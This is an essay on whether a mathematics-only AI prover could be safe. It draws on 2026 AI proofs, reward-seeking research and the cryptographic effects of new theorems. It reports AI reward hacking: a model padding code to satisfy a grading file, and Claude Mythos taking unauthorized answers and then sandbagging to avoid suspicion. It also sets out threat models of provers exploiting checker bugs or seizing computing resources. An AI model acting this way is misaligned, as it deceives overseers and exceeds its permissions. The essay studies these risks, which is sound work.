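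On September 8, OpenAI published its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how the speed of a fluid changes at every point, and the problem asked whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, a single agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work.

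How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a great deal of help from AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force.

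Even well-informed people had not expected this. Litt predicted in the same interview that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize problem on its own within ten years. Navier–Stokes is one of these problems, and an AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

### Could only a general model have done it?

General models solved these problems first, but that doesn't prove only a general model could solve them. The companies that build them have far more money and computing power than anyone building a specialised prover, and nobody has given a system like NanoProof a century of agent time.

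General models are also more convenient. Kripner and Straka point out that anyone can ask one for a proof without adapting it, whereas a search-based prover first needs specially prepared training data and a close connection to Lean. They consider it an open question whether a small model with a good search could match a large general one given the same amount of computing.

A better way to judge is by the abilities the general models used. Ju and colleagues built a system called Rethlas, which runs GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's general coding agent. One copy of the model writes a proof in ordinary language, another looks for errors, and the first revises it. The system also has a search engine with about 13.6 million mathematical statements. Rethlas settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, after the search engine found the key result. A second system, Archon,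 then translated the proof into Lean and filled in the gaps.

Rethlas needed a theorem from outside, and the disproof of the unit distance conjecture used a technique from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Broad knowledge helped in both cases, but it was knowledge of mathematics, not of people or the physical world. A system could in principle have that knowledge without knowing anything else. In practice, it would learn from papers, which reveal something about their authors, as Lean's libraries do.

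Research also takes skills that are not specifically mathematical, such as breaking up a problem, remembering what has failed and knowing when to give up on a plan. Ju and colleagues gave Rethlas explicit instructions for most of these. In one test, Rethlas proved a result in algebra. GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model used through its ordinary web page, produced a completely wrong proof of the same result.

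Litt regarded this kind of sustained work as the main obstacle for AI in mathematics, as in every other field. At the time, no model could do any task that takes a person six months. Litt would not be surprised if models also did good mathematical research once they could write software on that scale, and added, "I don't think there's anything special about math in this regard."

The best argument for Soares's view is probably that if hard mathematics requires long-range planning, a superhuman prover will be good at planning, which is useful for nearly everything. But a prover with no knowledge of people or computers still has nothing outside mathematics to plan about. The evidence so far does not rule out such a narrow system, although nobody has built one that can do research.

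Litt also noticed that the models were uneven within mathematics. They were better than Litt at contest-style inequalities, where they could write code to explore the possibilities, but weak in algebraic geometry. They mostly approached algebraic geometry problems by finding a similar result in the literature and going a step or two further. Litt observed this before the breakthroughs later in the year, but it shows that skill in one part of mathematics doesn't necessarily bring skill in another, let alone in everything else.

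### What mathematical training does to other abilities

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities. It examined more than 20 models trained to reason, and most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. The training method best predicted whether gains carried over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over much better than models trained by imitation, whatever their size.

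Huan and colleagues then compared the methods on the same base model, Qwen3-14B, using the same mathematics problems. For imitation, they had a larger model write out solutions, kept the ones with correct answers, and trained the smaller model to reproduce them. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. They tested both versions on four benchmarks of each kind:

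| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding, science and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the second figure under reinforcement, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

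Reinforcement and imitation both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation more than halved its average score on the tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changed the model. Reinforcement mostly changed how often the model used logical connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed its use of many words unrelated to the problems.

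A few tests account for much of the apparently broad gain from reinforcement. Reinforcement raised the score on the planning benchmark from 10.7 to 65.4, and imitation raised it even more. The model probably already had much of this ability, and training taught it to reason step by step and finish with an answer in the expected form. Algebra problems alone are unlikely to have taught it to plan so well. On the other three reasoning tests, reinforcement added an average of 9.5 points and imitation less than one.

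Later experiments mostly agree that reinforcement learning on mathematics does not harm a model's other abilities and often improves them slightly. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that several versions of this training maintained or slightly raised two small models' scores in coding and general reasoning. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to pick the best of several proposed solutions. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing computer programs, but training on programs did little to improve their performance in mathematics. One suggested reason is that tests of programs are less reliable than checks of mathematical answers, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests.

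The contrast between imitation and reinforcement may partly depend on whose solutions the model imitates. *ROSS* (2026) retrained a newer Qwen model on the model's own mathematical solutions, and its scores improved on every test of coding and instruction-following. Plain imitation of the model's own successful solutions improved those scores more than the paper's selective method did. Huan and colleagues had used another model's solutions, which may be why imitation did so much damage in their experiment.

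Some abilities hardly improve when a model is trained in other subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles and tested it on all four. Training in any of them improved its mathematics, but its scores in logic and puzzles barely changed unless it had trained on those. This is evidence against the idea that mathematics trains reasoning in general, since logic puzzles are so closely related to mathematics. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, links the pattern to pretraining data. Mathematics, code and science make up a large part of that data, and training in one of them helps with the others. Abstract logic is rarer and benefits much less from training in other subjects.

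If the survey is right, these experiments provide little evidence about a prover trained only on mathematics. Every model in them had already been trained on text about medicine, programming and conversation, and mathematical practice helped it use that knowledge. A prover without that knowledge could not learn which drug treats malaria by proving theorems. It might pick up general habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach. These could help it learn other subjects quickly if somebody later gave it the material, but none of the experiments tested that.

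### From provers to general models

Even if a prover stayed narrow, the methods used to build it might apply more widely. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and others discussed this on LessWrong after AlphaProof's success in 2024. Kosoy favoured a safety-conscious project to build proof assistants for agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoners and how to make them safe. Kosoy did not expect the theorems themselves to speed up AI much, because theorems did not drive AI progress.

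Another participant was more worried about the research than the theorems, because techniques for building provers could help companies make general models that reason better, and so bring powerful AI sooner. This participant pointed out that Google DeepMind had announced its experiment with Gemini alongside AlphaProof.

Kosoy asked how this would work in detail, since most subjects have no proof checker to grade a machine's practice. The other participant replied that a sufficiently capable language model could grade the reasoning instead, less precisely than a proof checker but possibly well enough.

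This has since happened, at least within mathematics. Seed-Prover 1.5 uses rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer, to train the model that writes its proof sketches. Rethlas uses one copy of a language model to check prose written by another, but only to correct a proof, not for training. Both methods could apply to any subject in which a model can tell good work from bad.

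Kosoy thought that a responsible group could limit the spread of its methods by keeping them secret, securing its computers and offering the prover only as a service to selected people. Kosoy did not consider Alphabet, Google's parent company, such a group. The other participant agreed about the precautions but doubted that the group could afford enough computing power on its own. Inside a large company, the ideas would probably reach the teams building general models, even if the people who came up with them objected.

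AI companies have little reason to keep their methods for mathematics separate from their other methods, because most of them took up mathematics for some further purpose. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told The Washington Post that some companies chose it as "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence". The essay *Math after AI* adds that solving an open problem is a good answer to people who doubt that AI can do research, because it is the easiest way to verify that a result is both new and interesting.

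Polu and Sutskever had given much the same reasons in 2020. They chose theorem proving partly because a computer can check the results and generate new problems. They also called it "reasoning-complete", meaning that proving theorems very likely takes general and flexible reasoning, so progress in it would be progress in reasoning more broadly. A prover that could only do mathematics would disappoint a company seeking that broader progress.

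## Does searching for proofs require agency?

An AI that only did mathematics could still do harm if more computers would help it with its work. The usual illustration is the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, in which people ask an AI to prove a conjecture about prime numbers, and it kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the proof. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a version in which the AI takes over the Earth's resources. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses the solar-system version as an example of a mistake that people often asked about.

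### What the story assumes

The AI in the story has nothing against people. It ends in disaster only because the AI has four properties:

1. *A goal about the world.* The AI wants a proof to turn up somewhere, such as in its own memory, and events in the world affect whether one does.
2. *Knowledge that computers exist.* It has to know that it runs on hardware and that more hardware would help.
3. *Means to act.* It needs a network connection, some machinery or a person willing to follow its instructions.
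4. *No limit on effort.* It takes every chance to improve its prospects, however small the improvement.

Even a goal like proving a theorem may set no limit on what an AI does, because the AI may never be quite certain that it has finished. Yudkowsky calls this kind of goal a once-off goal. No later event can undo a proof, so an AI that had achieved its goal would have no further reason to keep itself running. But suppose the AI is 99.9999 percent sure that its proof is correct, and could get to 99.99999 percent by checking it on a computer the size of a planet. If it cares about nothing else, it will build the computer to gain that extra certainty.

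In 2001 Yudkowsky did not expect an AI with broader goals to convert the solar system into computing hardware to find a proof. If the AI was working on the proof because somebody had asked for it, destroying that person would defeat the purpose. He compared the error to putting on your shoes before your socks, and thought an AI clever enough to convert the solar system would notice it. As an extra precaution, the AI could think harder about the consequences of any action that affected many grams of matter.

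The other way to cause the catastrophe is to make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which Yudkowsky called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want the Riemann hypothesis proved for the sake of other things, and they don't want it enough to kill six billion people. An AI given this goal without people's other values would have no reason to avoid killing them for a proof.

Developers of a confined prover would deliberately do something very similar. They would reward it only for proofs, and might also keep it from learning that people exist. Their plan therefore depends on removing at least one of the four properties, because the prover certainly won't hold back out of concern for anyone.

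### How the hypothesis was proved

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have a real part of ½. Knowing where the zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had found a new result about primes along the way. Claude volunteered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Reporters were careful to distinguish this result from a proof of the hypothesis, as in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

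Three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalization of it. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. He wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances covers just under six weeks.

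The proof builds on Stepanov's proof of a similar hypothesis about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. For example, (*x* − 1)² has the root 1 twice, and you can detect this by differentiating. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in the same way, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for studying the primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

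Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. Volunteers confirmed within about a day that the proof was correct.

This success does not test the catastrophe directly. Claude knew what computers were and could write and run programs, but nobody had made the proof its only goal, and it had no way to turn a planet into computers. The case does refute the cruder belief that any AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would first seek far more computing power than people would give it. In the failed August attempt, Claude offered a smaller theorem instead of looking for more computers. That attempt is perhaps more relevant, because a single-minded prover has the most reason to look for more computers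 when it is stuck.

Yudkowsky was not reassured. In a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz, he called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, harmless for now but made by a process that could enrich it further. Methods that work on theorems should also work on anything else that developers can test, including AI research. Williams considers it equally possible that the ability to prove such theorems does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

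### Choosing a thought

Claude's success doesn't settle how much agency the search for a proof requires. In an online discussion in the days of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked readers to picture someone looking at a differential equation and thinking "maybe I can differentiate both sides", or wondering whether it is a linear algebra problem in disguise. He argued that the person chooses such thoughts from a huge number of possible ones, much as they would choose an action, and has learned from experience which kinds of thought tend to help.

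Byrnes concluded that a mathematical AI needs a model of its subject, a planner that can produce many different thoughts, and a value function that estimates which ones are worth having. If 20 ideas are available at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion ways to proceed. A value function that narrows the choice to two ideas per step leaves 1,024. Byrnes thought an AI would have to learn this skill by reinforcement, as chess programs do, because a program that only imitates human games will not play much better than people.

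Another participant replied that predicting good mathematicians might be enough. To predict what a talented person will write next, a model has to distinguish good ideas from bad ones, so learning to predict also gives it a value function. You could ask such a model which lemmas a mathematician would try, and have a mechanical prover try them. The participant thought most research consists of matching new problems to known patterns. Byrnes disagreed because people began with no mathematics and had to search for the patterns.

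The systems built since then give each of them some support. AlphaProof began by predicting human text and proofs but learned mostly from its own attempts. Learning to predict seems to give a prover a good start, which reinforcement learning then improves further.

Even if Byrnes is right, the planner only has to choose thoughts. It could be excellent at deciding when to try induction and have no preferences about anything outside mathematics. Predicting what mathematicians write, on the other hand, is less safe than it sounds, because mathematicians are agents. A mathematician stuck on a long calculation may well ask for time on a bigger computer. A model that accurately predicts this mathematician will sometimes produce the same request, and if people connect its output to a computer, the request may become an action.

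### Why developers would add agency

Developers may give a prover more agency than it needs because agency makes it better. A tool AI only computes answers, and people approve and carry out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will be less intelligent than agents as well as less convenient, because an agent can also make choices about how it learns and thinks. It can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look up an answer.

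Suppose a prover has 24 hours of computing time and five possible approaches. If it divides the time equally, each approach gets a little under five hours. If it instead spends one hour on each, drops the three worst and divides the remaining time between the other two, each of those gets ten and a half hours in total. This takes only a little agency, none of it concerning the outside world. But the prover would do even better with another day or a second machine, and it could learn to request them if its developers let it. Gwern's reasoning applies to useful choices about hardware as well as useful choices about lemmas.

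A critic of the essay agreed that people would build agents but thought that most of their intelligence would come from a large, fixed model trained to predict data. The agent would be a comparatively thin layer around it. That fairly describes many of the systems that did research mathematics in 2026, but Rethlas's success against a newer model suggests that the layer still matters.

### Three things a prover might pursue

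"It only wants proofs" could mean at least three things, and they differ in how far they reach beyond mathematics:

| What the prover pursues | What settles it | Ways to get it without a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| That a proof exists | The axioms and the rules of logic | None |
| That the checker accepts | A program running on a computer | Exploit a bug in the checker, or replace the checker |
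| That reward arrives | The training program and whoever runs it | Either of those, or alter the record of rewards |

Whether a proof exists depends only on mathematics, so seizing a data center cannot make an unprovable statement provable. If a prover chooses each step only by whether a proof can continue from there, the right choice is the same however powerful its computer is. But *finding* a proof is a slightly different goal. It takes time and hardware, so it depends on the physical world, and this is the goal that causes trouble in Minsky's story.

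A proof checker with a bug can accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people began to worry about this in 2026, as AI systems became very good at finding bugs and wrote ever larger proofs. An agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless somebody asked it to, but thought the risk serious enough to write con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement.

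The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof took precautions that would also be appropriate if the prover were hostile. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers took the statement from mathlib and used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. They exported the proof to an inert file, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere, and ran several independently written checkers on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that con-leche checked the whole proof in three and a quarter minutes. Con-leche's own correctness proof assumes that set theory is consistent and does not cover the hardware, but con-leche is still very unlikely to accept a false proof.

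Better checkers do not help if the prover pursues reward, because the reward depends on more than the checker. AlphaProof's training, for example, penalizes each tactic, so an easy theorem yields more reward than a hard one. A system that pursued reward and knew about its operators might try to get them to ask easier questions, even though every proof it submitted would be valid.

During ordinary training, valid proofs, acceptance and reward nearly always occur together. A developer who sees only successful proofs therefore cannot tell which of the three the system has learned to pursue.

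### Tactics and tools

AlphaProof's search is an agent by the usual definition, because it chooses tactics based on how close they seem to bring it to a proof. But the only effects it takes into account are changes to a proof. None of the steps it can search through would give it access to a second computer, unless a tactic can run arbitrary code. A separate program sets the time limit for each search.

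The search looks for any sequence of tactics that the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug instead of proving the theorem. That would be a nuisance for mathematicians but not much of a threat to anyone else. The neural network that suggests the tactics could in principle have learned a goal of its own, but a goal about the outside world would require some representation of that world.

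A language-model agent working on the same theorem has many more possible actions. It can write programs, search for papers, read the files on its machine and start other agents, as the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did on a large scale. It has learned from its training text what computers, graders and companies are. If it pursued reward, it could look for the program that calculates it.

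Some models already do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos once gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

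### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Such anecdotes do not show how common the behaviour is, and a model can aim for reward without writing that it is. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking as the extent to which changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour.

To measure this, they train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that OpenAI's leadership values honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies then get a task that they can complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The first copy will keep the promise more often if the model follows its developers' wishes, and the second will if it follows the grader. They put the grader's preference in the training documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might otherwise recognise a test and behave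 accordingly.

They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The models broke their promises this often:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader. It had not simply made the model worse, because the late version was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but milder trend in 14 coding tests, where the supposed preferences concerned harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use. The influence of users and developers changed comparatively little over the same period.

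The effect was also strong in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. This version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference might come from the amount of training, its variety or the model itself, and one failed replication is not enough to tell which.

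### One environment or many

The variety of training tasks matters because guessing what the grader will reward is useful in almost any task, whereas most other skills are useful in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for this kind of reasoning about why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

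A simplified example of my-own-goal versus general-strategy competition makes the reason clearer. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training. In 2 percent of them it tries to work out what the grader wants, and in the rest it uses a habit that suits only the current environment. Suppose also that both approaches succeed equally often:

| Number of environments | Practice for each local habit | Practice for thinking about the grader |
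|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 attempts | 200 attempts |
| 100 | 98 attempts | 200 attempts |

With one environment, the local habit gets 49 times as much practice as thinking about the grader. With a hundred, thinking about the grader gets about twice as much practice as any single local habit. The two get equal practice at around 50 environments, or around 500 if the model initially thought about the grader a tenth as often. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a more careful toy model, similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

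AlphaProof's main training is close to the single-environment case. Its problems vary enormously, but Lean checks all the proofs by the same rules. With only one grader, a general skill at understanding graders gets no extra practice. This suggests that training a prover only in Lean puts less pressure on it to seek reward than the varied training of a general-purpose model would.

The prediction does not prove that such a prover would be safe, because it is only that one environment produces less pressure than another, not that it produces none. Training could still favour exploiting a bug in Lean. A prover that starts out as a general language model may also think about graders before it sees Lean. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, seeking reward is only one of a family of motivations that can all do equally well in training, although it is far from certain that any of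 them will arise.

Training in a single environment can also teach a system the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues cite a program that was rewarded for reaching a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead, which had worked just as well in training. The standard remedy is to vary the levels so that running right no longer reliably leads to the coin. For a prover, the equivalent would be to include faulty checkers in training and penalize proofs that exploit them. But a system that has to succeed with many different checkers has more reason to learn about checkers, which could encourage another mistaken goal. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger for theorem provers.

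### Keeping the world model and removing the agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has proposed almost the opposite of a mathematics-only AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe Scientist AI, which would know a great deal about the world but would not try to change it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

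Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will fail within fifty years. The system gives one theory of the bridge's steel a 70 percent chance of being right, and that theory implies a 1 percent risk of failure. A rival theory, with a 30 percent chance, implies a 20 percent risk. The answer is the weighted average, 6.7 percent. The system is supposed to report that figure whether or not it leads anyone to close the bridge.

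Scientist AI could answer many questions that a confined prover could not parse. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the risk that an AI agent's next action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A system with no information about people could not do this. But developers who use Scientist AI lose two protections. The system is no longer ignorant of people, and a proof checker cannot confirm that a probability such as 6.7 percent is correct.

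Byrnes's argument applies here too, because good theories are as hard to find as good proofs, and a system that looks for them has to choose what to think about. Bengio and colleagues hope to keep that search harmless by training the system towards the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions. In the ideal case, each question has one correct answer, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. A real neural network will only approximate the ideal, and if it had acquired a goal, it could hide a small bias in the approximation error. With a formal proof, a checker can at least find a wrong step.

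## Can a theorem change the world?

Even if a confined prover hides no messages in its proofs, has no information about people and has no goals outside mathematics, people will still learn its theorems and can act on them. The proposal assumes that this hardly matters, because pure mathematics has little effect on the world.

In 1940 the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet discovered a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. *Math after AI* cites this as an example of how hard it is to predict which mathematics will have applications. GPS now depends on relativity, and the encryption that protects much of the internet depends on number theory.

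Hardy was discussing a particular subject, but a general theorem prover has no fixed subject, because "theorem" describes the form of a statement, not its subject matter.

### Worldly questions in mathematical form

A theorem can be about anything defined precisely enough, including a computer program. At any moment, the memory of a running program is a string of 0s and 1s, which is also a number written in binary. The computer's rules turn each of these numbers into the next. So "this program prints 7 when you type 3" means that there is a list of numbers that starts with the memory just after you type 3, follows the rules at every step, and ends with a memory that has 7 in the place for output. That is a statement of arithmetic, although it would be very long written out in full.

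Lean makes this much shorter, because it is also a programming language. Here is an imaginary door lock:

```lean
def scramble (n : Nat) : Nat := (n * n + 7 * n) % 9973

theorem t1 : ∃ n, n < 10000 ∧ scramble n = 5525 := by
  exact ⟨1234, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The lock takes a code *n* of up to four digits, divides *n*² + 7*n* by 9973, and opens if the remainder is 5525. The symbol `∃` means "there is", so the theorem is that some code opens the lock. The proof supplies one, 1234, which the prover found without any information about doors. The tactic `decide` has Lean check the code by calculation. For 1234, *n*² + 7*n* is 1,531,394, which leaves a remainder of 5525.

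Keeping the proof inside the box would not protect the lock, because someone who gets only yes-or-no answers could ask whether any code below 5000 works, then keep halving the range until they had a working code, which would take at most 14 questions. A filter that releases one bit at a time does much less to limit what people can do to each other than what the AI can do to them.

Real ciphers are just as easy to put into this form, because their designers publish exact mathematical descriptions of them. The agents that verified Signal's protections in Lean relied on this for a good purpose. Physical questions take more work. An engineer could write equations for how a bridge sways and ask for a proof that it stays standing in any wind below 150 kilometres an hour. The theorem would be about the equations, and only measurements could show whether the real bridge obeys them. Nobody could ask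 which speech would win an election, because no equations describe voters well enough to be worth proving anything about.

### What people can do with a result

Most theorems still change very little outside mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is a good example, despite its fame. Most mathematicians already believed it, and anyone who wanted to use it could assume it. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast way to test whether a number is prime that is guaranteed to work if a generalized version of the hypothesis is true, and programmers could run the test without waiting for a proof.

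An algorithm is different, because nobody can run one just by assuming that it exists. This suggests sorting results by what they let people do:

| Result | What people gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of something they already assumed | Certainty | The Riemann hypothesis |
| A faster algorithm | Quicker calculations, if the algorithm is practical | Shorter routes through a network |
| A way to break a cipher | Other people's secrets | Fast factoring |

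The categories overlap, since a method for breaking a cipher is also an algorithm. A result can also be a great advance in the theory of algorithms without making any real calculation faster.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths result

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents faster algorithms for two of the most studied problems in computer science. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it.

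The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For example, the list 8, −3, 1, −5, 4 contains 8, −3 and −5, which do. The textbook method sorts the list and then, for each number, sweeps once through the rest for a pair that cancels it. This takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method tries every point as a possible stop between every pair, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

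For decades, nobody could lower either exponent. Computer scientists began to assume that nobody ever would, and used this assumption to explain why they were stuck on many other problems. They did this with reductions, which use a solution to one problem to solve another. Suppose you have points on three horizontal lines, at heights 0, 1 and 2, and want to know whether a sloping or vertical line passes through one point from each. Points at horizontal positions *a*, *b* and *c* line up exactly when *a* + *c* = 2*b*, as 1, 4 and 7 do. So this is a question about sums, and it is as hard as 3SUM, up to small factors.

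The new algorithms refute both assumptions:

| | Shortest paths | 3SUM |
|---|---|---|
| Old exponent | 3 | 2 |
| New exponent | 2.9995 | 1.9992 |
| Time saved with a million points or numbers | A factor of about 1.007 | A factor of about 1.011 |
| Size at which the saving reaches a factor of 2 | About 10⁶⁰² | About 10³⁷⁶ |

The third row comes from raising a million to the power of the difference between the exponents, which is 0.0005 for shortest paths. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no network will be large enough to halve the time. Even these figures overstate the improvement, because this way of measuring speed ignores fixed multipliers, called constants. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical. On any real road map, the textbook method would be much faster.

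The result still matters a great deal to theorists. Reductions that researchers once used to argue that problems were hard now extend the faster algorithm to dozens of problems, immediately improving their best exponents. These include choosing what to pack in a knapsack and comparing the folded shapes of RNA molecules. For other problems, the result only removes evidence that they are hard. For example, nobody yet has a much faster way to tell whether any three of *n* points in a plane lie on a line, but there is now less reason to think it impossible.

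Later improvements could make such a method practical, but this is far from certain. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to about 2.81, and programmers have sometimes used his method for large matrices. Theorists have since lowered the exponent below 2.372, but nobody runs their algorithms because the constant factors are too large.

### Factoring and RSA

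A theorem would have a much larger effect if it led to a practical way of factoring large numbers, because the encryption method RSA depends on factoring being hard. In an example with tiny numbers, a bank picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the bank the number 4 in secret, a customer cubes it to get 64 and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message.

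The bank decrypts 31 by raising it to the power of a secret exponent, 7, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. To find the secret exponent, the bank took the factors of 33, which are 3 and 11, and multiplied 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20. It then looked for a number that, when multiplied by the public exponent, 3, gives one more than a multiple of 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can do the same. A typical real key has 617 digits, and no publicly known method could factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

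As discussed earlier, a request for a number's prime factors has only one right answer, which leaves the AI no room to hide a message. Such requests are still dangerous to allow, because the number might be somebody's encryption key. Releasing only yes or no would hardly help. The owner of the box could ask whether the number has a prime factor below some limit, halve the range each time, and find the smaller prime after about 1,024 questions for a 2,048-bit key. A proof that some short program factors every large number quickly would be worse, because anyone with the program could read other people's encrypted messages without the AI.

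Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People trust RSA because many clever mathematicians have failed to break it, and that is weaker evidence if something much cleverer is about to try. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) makes a similar point about cryptography in general. The standard definitions of security already cover an attacker that uses AI, but they rest on assumptions that certain problems are hard, and AI may find attacks that people missed. The paper therefore tries to base cryptography on the fundamental limits of computation. A powerful prover might help with that by proving that some problem is hard.

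One theorem has already changed what governments do about encryption. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Nobody has yet built one large enough, but ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities want to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031. They can't safely wait for the machine because, according to the US National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A mathematical breakthrough in 2030 could likewise expose messages that people send today.

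### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is on AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key, but it works only when AES scrambles the data in fewer rounds than usual. Neither attack affected any system in use.

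That month *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) introduced 191 code-breaking tasks, mostly taken from competitions that the US standards agency, NIST, had run to choose new ciphers. While attempting them, language models found a previously unknown way to recover the secret key in one entry, SpoC, and an error in the published security proof of another, KINDI. NIST had not adopted either as a standard, but experts had been able to criticize both for years.

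The next results concerned encryption already in use. Two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM helps protect about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large internet company. On November 30, after two weeks of rumours, including a false claim that RSA had been broken, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new quantum attack on both standards, while the other three support the security of lattice encryption.

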